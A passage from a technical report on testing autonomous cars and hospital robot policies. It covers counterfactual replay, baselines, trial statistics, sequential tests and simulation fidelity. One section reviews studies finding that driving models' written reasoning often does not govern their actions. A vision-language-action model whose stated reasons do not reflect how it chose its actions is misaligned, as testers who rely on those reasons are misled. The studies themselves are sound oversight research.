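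In the third tier, NIST will replay the scenario with different actions and compare the outcomes. A real drive can't provide this comparison because it records only one outcome, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains. That study therefore reruns the same simulated world in CARLA and changes what the car does. The accuracy of any such comparison depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

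The tester has to decide how far back to start the replay. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) starts it the vehicle's minimum reaction time before the failure, changes the planner and checks whether the failure still occurs. Starting much earlier could produce a completely different scenario, but a short replay misses bad decisions made before it starts. Suppose the car in the example above never brakes and hits the slower one after two seconds. If the replay starts half a second before impact, the gap is already down to 5 m and braking can't prevent the crash. Replaying from the beginning shows that ordinary braking would have prevented it.

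Longer replays are less reliable because other people would have reacted to the changed action. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. This assumption is reasonable for half a second, but over five seconds a pedestrian who saw the car slow down might well start to cross.

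Testers can also classify collisions as avoidable or unavoidable without replaying them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. The stopping room required is v²/(2a) + 1.5 m, where v is the car's speed and a is braking of 6.5 m/s², which gives 9.2 m at 10 m/s. By this rule, 39.8 percent of the collisions the method provoked with CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable, compared with 84.1 percent for a learned controller. The rule checks only whether the car had room, not whether the controller had any reason to use it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in which a safe course of action always exists, so any incident is the autopilot's failure.

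### Who decides what the best action was?

NIST will define the "optimal baselines" for the third tier itself and leave the thresholds for acceptable performance to regulators and industry. But choosing a baseline already requires judging how much delay is acceptable to reduce risk. Suppose slowing for the corner adds four seconds to the ward robot's trip, and taking it fast causes a collision once in 1,000 passes. If the evaluator treats a collision as equivalent to an hour's delay, taking the corner fast has an expected penalty of 3,600 / 1,000 = 3.6 seconds. That is less than four seconds, so going fast is optimal. If a collision is equivalent to ten hours' delay, the expected penalty is 36 seconds and the robot should slow down.

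The baseline also depends on what information evaluators use to set it, which NIST's plan does not specify. Regret, a standard measure, is the reward for the best action in hindsight minus the reward for the action taken. If a robot slows down at a blind corner and nothing is there, the best action in hindsight was to go round at full speed, so regret would penalise the robot for its caution. To keep luck out of the comparison, evaluators would have to choose the best action using only what the robot could have sensed at the time.

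Regret is also hard to compare between situations because some have much larger rewards at stake than others. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) gives an example in which ordinary regret fails to identify the worse of two decisions. The paper's corrected version of regret scores each decision from zero to one, based on how likely the decision is among the behaviours expected in that context. With this version, the worse decision scores 0.56 and the other 0.34.

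Another option is to compare the machine with a good human driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. This standard is easier to defend than an abstract optimum. However, the comparison starts only once a conflict exists, so a car that kept getting into conflicts and then braked very well would still rate highly.

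Often there is no single best action. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, interviewed experts about how automated vehicles should handle ambiguous everyday traffic, using overtaking a cyclist as a case study. The reasons the experts gave depended on the context, and several often applied at once. When a patient with a walking frame comes down the corridor, the ward robot could wait, back into a doorway or creep past along the wall. An evaluation with one correct answer would mark two of these as errors. A fairer evaluation would define a set of acceptable actions and count only actions outside it as errors. People who know the ward would have to help define the set, since they would know, for instance, which doorways must stay clear.

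### Can testers diagnose a robot from the outside?

In the fourth tier, evaluators look for patterns in the departures from the baseline, without needing to know in advance what patterns to expect. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method that groups recordings of failures, names each group and calculates its share of the total. A hospital might learn this way that most of the ward robot's bad decisions happen near open doors.

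An evaluator who knows only that a robot failed to stop for someone stepping out of a doorway would not know why. The robot's cameras might miss people in doorways, or it might see them but wrongly predict that they will stay put. It might also keep going even though it correctly predicts that they will step out, because its training rewarded speed. The first problem needs better sensing, the second better prediction and the third different priorities.

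NIST treats the system as a closed box at every tier, so manufacturers don't have to share their software. In a 2018 report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, Sparrow and colleagues argued that closed-box tests and measures of overall performance cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable. They reasoned that testers can be confident about untested situations only if they know why the system behaves as it does. To find out, testers need to compare the machine's internal picture of the world with reality, then check the conclusions it draws from that picture, and finally whether its choice fits those conclusions and its goals.

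The best example from Sparrow and colleagues is a pair of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary fire engines. The cars' radar produced many false alarms for stationary objects, and they thought it likely that the system ignored such signals by design, to avoid needless and dangerous stops. If so, the software was working as intended, even though the crashes look like failures of perception, and making it more sensitive would have caused more sudden braking. Testers need to know whether such a crash reflects a defect that engineers can fix or a trade-off that somebody has to decide.

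The case for closed-box testing is partly practical. A regulator can give every manufacturer the same test without relying on the manufacturer's own explanation. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a method for predicting failures of vision-language-action models, uses only their outputs because internal measures take extra computing, need adapting to each model and may not be available at all. There may also be nothing suitable to inspect, because some systems, as Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge, don't cleanly separate perception, reasoning and choice. Many policies now turn images into movements within a single network.

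Testers can also design tests that separate the causes of bad decisions. If NIST's simulator gives a driving system the true positions and speeds of everything around it, any bad decision must come from reasoning or choice. Running the same scenario with simulated camera images would then show how much perception errors contribute to bad decisions.

*Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms in simulation. Ten of its tasks require memory but only simple movements, ten give exact instructions but require precise or well-timed movements, and ten require both memory and difficult movements. The best system, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, had a success rate of 52.7 percent on the memory tasks, 39.0 percent on the movement tasks and 12.0 percent on the combined tasks.

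The team then looked for the first unrecoverable error in each failed rollout. Fixed rules checked the simulator's records, a language model reviewed the video and action history in cases the rules couldn't settle, and people decided the uncertain ones. Physical execution accounted for 55.3 percent of the GPT-6 Astra agent's failures and 41.4 percent of those of G0.5, a vision-language-action model. Perception and reasoning accounted for another 27.7 percent of G0.5's failures. This method helps diagnose failures without access to the models' internals, but it relies on a simulator that records exactly what happened, and a hospital ward has no such record.

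Human reviewers can diagnose failures fairly consistently. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people independently sorted 30 failed rollouts into planning, navigation and handling errors, and all three agreed on six of the seven classed as planning failures. But reviewers who see the same recording can also agree on a wrong explanation.

### Does looking inside help?

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the kind of evidence that Sparrow and colleagues wanted. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The team trained a second network to break the policy's internal activity into simpler features. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", if it was active almost only when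 that description was true, and checked the names on new rollouts. They also forced some features to stay on, which in OpenVLA made the arm move as the feature's name described for 12 of 14 movements.

The features were very good at detecting failure but much worse at diagnosing it. For π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that used them caught 99 percent of failures and raised a false alarm in 3 percent of successful rollouts. Explanations generated from them identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record, and in three of eight cases on a physical robot. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to the limited set of named features, which does not cover every phase of a task, so a richer set may do better.

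Detecting failures does not always require internal access either. In *SAFE* (2025), some methods that check how well several possible actions sampled from the policy agree predicted failure better on certain unfamiliar tasks than methods that use the model's internal features. However, generating ten possible actions took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as generating one, which the paper describes as too slow for real robots. Using internal features added less than a millisecond of computing.

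Sparrow and colleagues are right that a list of failures doesn't explain why they happened, but access to a learned policy's internals doesn't yet reliably explain it either. For now, a regulator would probably learn more from well-designed closed-box tests, supplemented by the robot's sensor recordings.

### Can testers believe a robot's stated reasons?

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a simpler way to judge their decisions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the planned path even when the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

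A direct test is to change the text and see whether the car's path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The effect was largest in Alpamayo-1.5, where changing the decision moved the path 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the opposite meaning.

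AutoVLA's car went the way its unedited text said in 187 of the 202 scenes where the text stated a direction. Alpamayo-1.5's car did so in only 71 of 155, slightly under half. Although AutoVLA's text and actions usually match, the text has little effect on what the car does.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in ORION. Its stated intentions matched its speed changes more consistently than the other models' did. But when the researchers inserted text that made the car slow down, then shuffled the words into nonsense, the effect was almost identical (0.44 m less predicted travel in three seconds, compared with 0.43 m). Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

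Nguyen and colleagues are more positive about Alpamayo-1.5. Text about a car ahead made it travel 20 m less over about six seconds on an empty road. The two studies are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues tested braking and acceleration, while the coin-toss result concerns left and right. Nguyen and colleagues also used the CARLA simulator, whose images differ from the real footage the model learned from. This probably made the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text, so they treat their figures as upper bounds.

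A mismatch between words and movement can still be a warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks for mismatches while the car is driving. Comparing the text with the planned path is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a car to follow, while the path is a list of coordinates.

Conventional planning software can log the constraints, options and safety checks that produced each movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) turns such logs into reasoning text and trains a driving model on that text, so the training examples contain the true reasons for each movement. The trained model could still learn to write the text and choose the path separately. To check for this, testers would have to edit the model's reasoning and see whether the car's path changes.

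## How many real trials are enough?

Testers count finished deliveries, broken rules or bad decisions over a limited number of rollouts, and the count would differ if they ran the same test again. How many rollouts they need depends on what they want to show. Seventy are enough to show that the ward robot usually delivers a blanket, but they might need hundreds of thousands to show that it hardly ever injures a patient.

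### Reading a 90 percent success rate

If the ward robot delivers nine blankets out of ten, its true success rate may be well below 90 percent. A robot with a true rate of 80 percent would deliver at least nine in 38 percent of such tests. Even one with a true rate of 60 percent would do so in about 5 percent of them.

To calculate a confidence interval, testers work backwards from the result to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. If p is the true success rate and the rollouts are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in n rollouts is:

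P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The Clopper–Pearson method finds both ends of the interval directly from this formula. Suppose the robot succeeds in 63 of 70 rollouts, or 90 percent. The lower end is the value of p at which the probability of 63 or more successes is 2.5 percent. The upper end is the value at which the probability of 63 or fewer successes is 2.5 percent. NVIDIA gives the interval as 80.5 to 95.9 percent. For the same observed rate over 1,030 rollouts, the interval is 88.0 to 91.8 percent.

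The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of rollouts, so nearly 15 times as many rollouts make it about a quarter as wide. If the hospital requires a success rate of at least 85 percent, a 90 percent success rate over 70 rollouts (63 successes) doesn't show that the robot meets the requirement, but the same rate over 1,030 rollouts (927 successes) does.

Researchers rarely run that many on a physical robot. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that the interval at 50 rollouts is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

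Readers who compare two policies by checking whether their intervals overlap can miss a real difference. If one policy succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts and another in 30 of 50, their intervals overlap, at 66 to 90 percent and 45 to 74 percent. But if the policies were equally good, a gap this large would appear in less than 5 percent of such comparisons. A direct test of the difference is more sensitive because the first policy's true success rate is unlikely to be near the bottom of its interval while the second's is near the top.

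### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the robot completes 100 handovers without once catching a patient's drip line. The observed failure rate is zero, but nobody would conclude that it can never happen. If the true probability of catching a line is p, the probability of n clean handovers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p that would make such a run only 5 percent likely:

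(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This bound puts the whole 5 percent risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided interval, with 2.5 percent at each end, would have an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

After 100 clean handovers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, a robot that made 60 handovers a day would catch a drip line almost twice a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need 3,000 clean handovers. If they plan for one failure, they need about 4,700, because the upper bound after n handovers is then about 4.7/n.

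*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles, all of which must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

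Even then, the fleet would have shown only that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Estimating its actual death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, would require data on about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

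The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Over 12.5 years, engineers would replace the software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and robotaxi companies have driven most of their miles in commercial service.

A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that the ward robot seriously injures someone no more than once in 100,000 deliveries, the hospital needs 300,000 deliveries without a serious injury. One robot making six deliveries an hour, day and night, would take 5.7 years to complete them.

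### Running a fair trial

More rollouts reduce random error but not bias. If testers run the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one may score higher because the light is better. A hospital could compare two versions of the ward robot's policy using the procedure from the Toyota study (2025; *Science Robotics*, 2026).

Testers first write down what counts as success. Toyota's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group rescored about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original scores about success in 2.3 percent of cases and about the individual questions in 6.3 percent. Errors of that size matter little when the success rates of two policies differ by 30 percentage points, but they could hide or create a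 difference of two points.

Next, the testers choose a fixed set of starting conditions and run both policies from each one. For the ward robot, these might be 50 arrangements of shelf, corridor and patient. Toyota's operators saw a picture of the required scene laid over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. This worked well for flat objects but less well for tall ones, which looked distorted in the overlay. Operators also found it hard to reproduce scenes with food, liquids or anything the robot had cut up.

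The policies should be tested in random order. Toyota grouped its rollouts into bundles, each with one rollout per policy from the same starting arrangement, and shuffled the order of the policies within each bundle. If the light changes or a gripper wears down over the day, it then affects all the policies about equally.

The people running and scoring the rollouts should not know which policy is controlling the robot. Otherwise, they might give a promising new policy a few extra seconds to recover or score a clumsy handover more leniently. Toyota's operators needed this blinding because they had to use judgement to decide when to end a rollout. They stopped the robot when it succeeded, behaved dangerously, made no progress for a while or got stuck in a loop.

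Finally, the testers need a rule for ending the whole trial. They can fix the number of rollouts in advance, as Toyota did, or use a statistical test designed for early stopping. They must not keep running rollouts until their preferred policy is ahead.

### What 1,800 real rollouts showed

Toyota's team tested whether training a policy on many tasks improves its performance on a particular one. They trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. For each short task, they compared this model with a fine-tuned version, which had extra training on that task, and with a policy trained only on that task. For the long tasks, they left out the general model, which had not been trained on them.

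The robots had two arms and worked at a table. The three short tasks, such as moving a kiwi to the centre of the table, had been part of the general training. The five long tasks were new. They included fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple, which could take three minutes.

The team ran 50 real rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. That added up to 1,800 rollouts, with 1,200 for the short tasks, 500 for the long ones, and 100 for a test with smaller training sets. The team also ran more than 47,000 rollouts in simulation, about 200 per combination.

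Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned model did better than the single-task policy in every comparison, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. Under normal conditions on physical robots, the fine-tuned model was statistically better on two of the three short tasks. On the long tasks, the success rate distinguished the two policies in two of five cases, and the share of milestones completed distinguished them in four. The single-task policy never finished setting a breakfast table. A model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the breakfast demonstrations got further, on average, than the single-task policy trained on all of them.

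The general model did poorly without fine-tuning. On physical robots, it was worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons and indistinguishable from it in the other five.

The team also tested the short tasks under shifted conditions. On physical robots, they used either unfamiliar objects and clutter or a different robot station from the one where the task's demonstrations were collected. In simulation, they mainly changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. The fine-tuned model was statistically better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under shifted ones. On physical robots, it was better in two of five shifted comparisons. The evidence that general training makes a policy more robust therefore comes mostly from simulated changes in appearance.

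Some of the individual task results could be due to chance. The team corrected for comparing several policies on each task, but not for the number of tasks. With 16 independent tasks and a 5 percent risk of a false difference on each, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent.

The fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5 percent of simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, compared with 68.5 percent for the single-task policy. This surprising gap was almost certainly not due to chance. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting position. Some demonstrations began with the robot standing still, and the model had apparently learned to do the same. Strangely, the problem disappeared when the team changed the lighting and textures.

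Toyota's team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, so that differences between policies would show up. The success rates themselves would therefore be of little use to a buyer.

### Where simulation and reality disagreed

The team ran the three short tasks both in simulation and on physical robots. For two of them, the success rates differed greatly:

| Task and policy | Simulation | Physical robot | Physical robot with the simulation's time limit |
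|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, general | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, general | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

In the mug task, the robot had to turn a mug the right way up. Much of the difference between the simulated and real results came from when rollouts ended. The simulator stopped every rollout at a fixed time, even if the robot was about to finish, while the operators let a physical robot make mistakes and recover. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real rollouts, the mug results for the single-task and fine-tuned policies came close to the simulated ones.

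The time limit doesn't explain the kiwi results. The fine-tuned policy often stayed still in simulation but started moving almost immediately on the physical robot. The simulation showed no clear difference between the fine-tuned and single-task policies, although the fine-tuned one succeeded almost twice as often on the physical robot.

### An error found afterwards

After finishing the evaluations, the team found that a bug had affected the general model's training data. They had rescaled the recorded positions and movements to a common range before training, using different scaling values for each data source, but the bug applied the wrong source's values to some examples.

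Repeating the real rollouts would have cost too much, so the team corrected the general model and tested it on the 16 simulated tasks. The correction made little difference under normal conditions, but under shifted conditions the corrected model did better on four tasks and on average. The original results therefore probably understate the benefits of general training, although the team did not repeat the comparison with a corrected fine-tuned model. *Data from* (2026), the study's published data set, includes the corrected model's results, so other researchers can check the comparison.

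Blind scoring and random order could not have revealed this mistake, because the trials measured the policies the team had actually trained. The mistake affected only what the results showed about the training method.

### Stopping early without cheating

Suppose the hospital plans 50 pairs of rollouts, finds the new policy slightly ahead but not by enough to conclude that it is better, and runs 20 more pairs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) explains that this invalidates an ordinary test, which requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance and the results to be analyzed only once. Every extra look at the data is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. With five evenly spaced looks, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the overall risk rises to about 14 percent.

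A sequential test lets testers check the results after every pair of rollouts. In Snyder and colleagues' method, testers set the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of error beforehand. The test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or ends without a winner if the trials run out first. This method needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

Their later method, in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles partial credit. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money, X₀ = 1, and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

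Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1. The tester may change ξ based on earlier results, but must set it before seeing the next one. If the money reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the money by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If both succeed or both fail, the money stays the same. Eight wins without a loss bring the money to 25.6 and end the test. If the true success rates are 90 and 70 percent, the new policy wins 27 percent of pairs and loses 7 percent, and the test takes about 50 pairs on average.

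Early stopping is safe because the money has no tendency to grow if the new policy is no better. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20, so the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent no matter how often the tester checks the results.

Partial credit speeds up the test because it makes use of pairs in which both policies fail. If the new policy gets three-quarters of the way through a delivery and the old one a quarter, the money grows by 25 percent, while a test based only on success would learn nothing. The team applied both methods to Toyota's rollouts, comparing the fine-tuned and single-task policies on the long tasks:

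| Five tasks, two policies | Fixed number of rollouts | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The savings vary by task. With partial credit, one simulated task needed only 10 pairs, while the bicycle task used all 50 without reaching a decision. The savings also depend on the size of the original test, and would have been much smaller if Toyota had planned 25 rollouts per policy instead of 50.

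A test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm can be wrong about far more than 5 percent of the winners it declares. Suppose only ten of every 100 new policies are improvements, and the test detects eight of them. If it also wrongly approves 5 percent of the other 90, it declares 12 or 13 winners, and more than a third of them are mistakes. *Beyond Binary Success* states its main guarantee as a limit on the share of declared winners that are mistakes, but Ville's inequality limits only the chance of approving a policy when it is no better.

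Early stopping is more useful for choosing a policy than for approving one. After 10 pairs, the hospital might know that the new policy is better but have only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. The ordinary confidence interval is also invalid, because the tester stopped when the new policy was doing well. A hospital that needs to know the success rate should run a fixed number of rollouts with the chosen policy.

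### Spreading the trials across laboratories

A single laboratory can set up only a limited number of scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers many more through blind paired comparisons in which each evaluator chooses the scene and the task. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator starts both policies from closely matched positions, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, picks a winner and explains the choice.

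To turn these pairs into a ranking, a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model gives every policy a strength, θ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's strength is higher by 1, it should win 73 percent of the time. The team added terms for the difficulty of the task, because a task that neither policy can do gives little evidence of which is stronger. The standard formula depends only on differences in strength, so such a ranking can't show whether the top policy is good enough for a hospital.

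To check the ranking, the evaluators followed each of the 612 pairwise comparisons by running the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 rollouts in total. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all the rollouts more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the pairwise ranking and the ranking from all the rollouts came from the same scenes, while the conventional test used different ones.

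Letting evaluators choose the tasks produces variety, but not a random sample of the jobs that robots will do. It also makes it hard to measure the effect of one condition, such as the camera angle, because other conditions change too. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that purpose.

Results can also be missing. RoboArena teams must evaluate other teams' policies to get their own tested, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished, and describes this as a form of benchmark hacking. The leaderboard now marks policies that have too few results.

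A warning about small samples helps if comparisons are missing at random, but not if evaluators are more likely to abandon some results than others. Suppose two policies are equally good, but evaluators abandon a quarter of the comparisons that the first one is losing. Its recorded win rate would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.375), or 57 percent, and more comparisons would make this false lead look more certain. Hiding the policies' names makes such selection harder, though a team might recognise its own policy by how the robot moves.

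### What more trials cannot fix

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the success rate under test conditions, which may differ from conditions on the ward. Suppose the ward robot succeeds in 99 percent of deliveries by day and 80 percent at night, and 30 percent of its deliveries are at night. Its success rate in service is 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 80 = 93.3 percent. If testers run 10,000 trials, all by day, they will get a confidence interval of about 98.8 to 99.2 percent. Another 10,000 daytime trials would narrow the interval around 99 percent without moving it closer to 93.3 percent.

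Tests under shifted conditions help only if testers choose the right shifts. Toyota's team chose shifts that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make many rollouts fail. Avoiding such failures makes sense when comparing policies, since two policies that both fail are hard to tell apart. But a hospital would particularly want to know how the robot performs under the conditions that were left out.

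The formulas for confidence intervals, the 3/n rule and sequential tests also assume that trials are independent. Suppose 10 volunteers each take part in 10 handovers. Some hold out a steady hand and others have a tremor, so results with the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between two results with the same person is ρ, then n trials in groups of m are worth about this many independent ones:

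n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 100 handovers give about as much information as 27 independent trials. More handovers with the same 10 volunteers could never raise that number above about 33. The testers would learn much more from 100 volunteers doing one handover each.

Trials can also share a robot, a room or a week. All of Toyota's rollouts for a given policy used a single trained network. Training involves chance, so a second network trained on the same data might perform differently. The study's intervals don't include that variation.

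The T-shirt-folding policy that stopped working when its laboratory was reorganised shows how much a condition shared by every trial can matter. Its first 20 rollouts sampled only one laboratory layout, and 2,000 more in that layout would not have revealed the problem.

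## When can simulation stand in for real trials?

Simulated trials are much cheaper than real ones, but they can mislead. In Toyota's kiwi task, the policy that worked best on the physical robot did not have the highest score in simulation.

A simulator has two jobs, which Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, write as two functions:

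next state = f(state, action)

image = g(state)

For the ward robot, f would compute how the blanket moves when the gripper closes on it, and g would render what the cameras see. An error in either one affects the whole rollout. If g renders a colour wrongly, the policy may reach for the wrong place, and from then on the simulated robot is in a situation the real one would never have entered.

### Physics engines

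A physics engine stores every object as a shape with a mass and a few material properties. At each time step, it finds which shapes are touching, calculates the forces between them and moves them accordingly. A renderer then draws the scene.

Contact is hard to simulate because a small error in one number can reverse the result. Suppose the ward robot lifts a 300-gram cup by pressing on each side with a force of 5 newtons. The cup weighs about 3 newtons, and friction can support at most 2 × 5 × μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between gripper and cup. The cup stays up only if μ is at least 0.3. If the simulator uses 0.35 but the real cup is wet and has a coefficient of 0.25, the robot never drops it in simulation but always drops it on the ward.

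Soft objects are even harder to simulate because they can bend in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip and push a T-shaped block into position. When they tried to reproduce the tasks in IsaacLab, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot simulator, they had to model the rope as a chain of jointed segments. They left out the sloth task because they couldn't stably simulate a gripper holding the sloth.

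For IsaacLab, the Pearson correlation (r) between the policies' simulated and real success rates was 0.649 for the block and only 0.237 for the rope. An r of 1 means that the two rates, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

A simulated benchmark can also fail to separate good policies from bad ones. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several policies extra training on the LIBERO benchmark and ran 4,500 simulated rollouts with each. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their performance on a real robot ranged from poor to good.

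Some benchmarks test policies both in simulation and on physical robots. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real tasks for three types of robot. The simulated tasks are meant to show a policy's weaknesses. Twelve of them test whether the policy still works with new lighting, backgrounds and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Six test memory. In one of these, an object moves out of sight on a conveyor belt, and the robot must pick a matching one from those that follow. The rest test precision, long tasks and unfamiliar instructions.

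The real tasks expose policies to contact, sensor noise and motor errors that the simulation doesn't fully capture. Developers can submit a policy over the internet, and the test site keeps the lighting, layout and reset procedure the same for everyone. Chen and colleagues connected 30 policies to both the simulated and real tasks through a single interface, which makes it easy to run the same policy in both. But a difference in scores measures the simulator's error only if the task and starting positions also match.

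### Scenes rebuilt from video

Testers can make a simulator resemble a particular place by filming it. One method, *Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as a large collection of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until pictures drawn from them match the video's frames. The robot's simulated cameras, including one on a moving wrist, can then view the scene from any angle.

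With PolaRiS, a user films the scene for two to five minutes. The software turns the video into a 3D scene made of blobs, extracts solid surfaces from them for a physics engine, and generates 3D models of the loose objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and is usually ready within an hour. A hospital could film its own store room and test policies in a simulated copy of it.

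Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes at two universities. They ran 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts of each policy in each scene, and scored partial progress as well as success. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.9, and the lowest for any one scene was 0.81.

Those results depended on training the policies further on simulated images. Without this, the correlation was too low to rank them reliably. The team collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and mixed them with real training data, with simulated data making up a tenth of the mix. The extra training took less than half an hour, and training for too long lowered the correlation again. The extra training also changes the policy, so unless the hospital put the retrained version on its robot, it would be testing a slightly different policy from the one it used.

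PolaRiS attributes most of the remaining gap to appearance, based on an experiment that mixed real and simulated parts. Performance did not fall when a policy saw real camera images but the arm followed simulated joint movements. It fell by about 25 percent across three tasks when the policy saw simulated images while a real arm carried out its movements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drop could come partly from simulated contact. The objects in the second test existed only in the simulator, and PolaRiS uses the physics engine's default settings for contact. The first test did not involve simulated contact, because the arm was handling real objects.

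Zhang and colleagues improved both the images and the physics. They modelled each object as a set of small masses joined by springs, and adjusted the springs until the model moved like the real object in a video of someone handling it. They also corrected the colours, because they had scanned the scenes with a phone whose camera renders colours differently from the robot's. Removing either step lowered the correlation on every task:

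| Correlation with real success rates | Packing the toy | Threading the rope | Pushing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | could not run | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Colour mattered most for the block and the rope, and physics mattered most for the soft toy, so a tester can't assume that a simulator that works for one task will work for another. The policies had no extra training on simulated images, which makes this a cleaner test than PolaRiS. However, the comparison included half-trained versions of each policy, and a high correlation is easier to get when some policies mostly fail and others mostly succeed.

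### Learned world models

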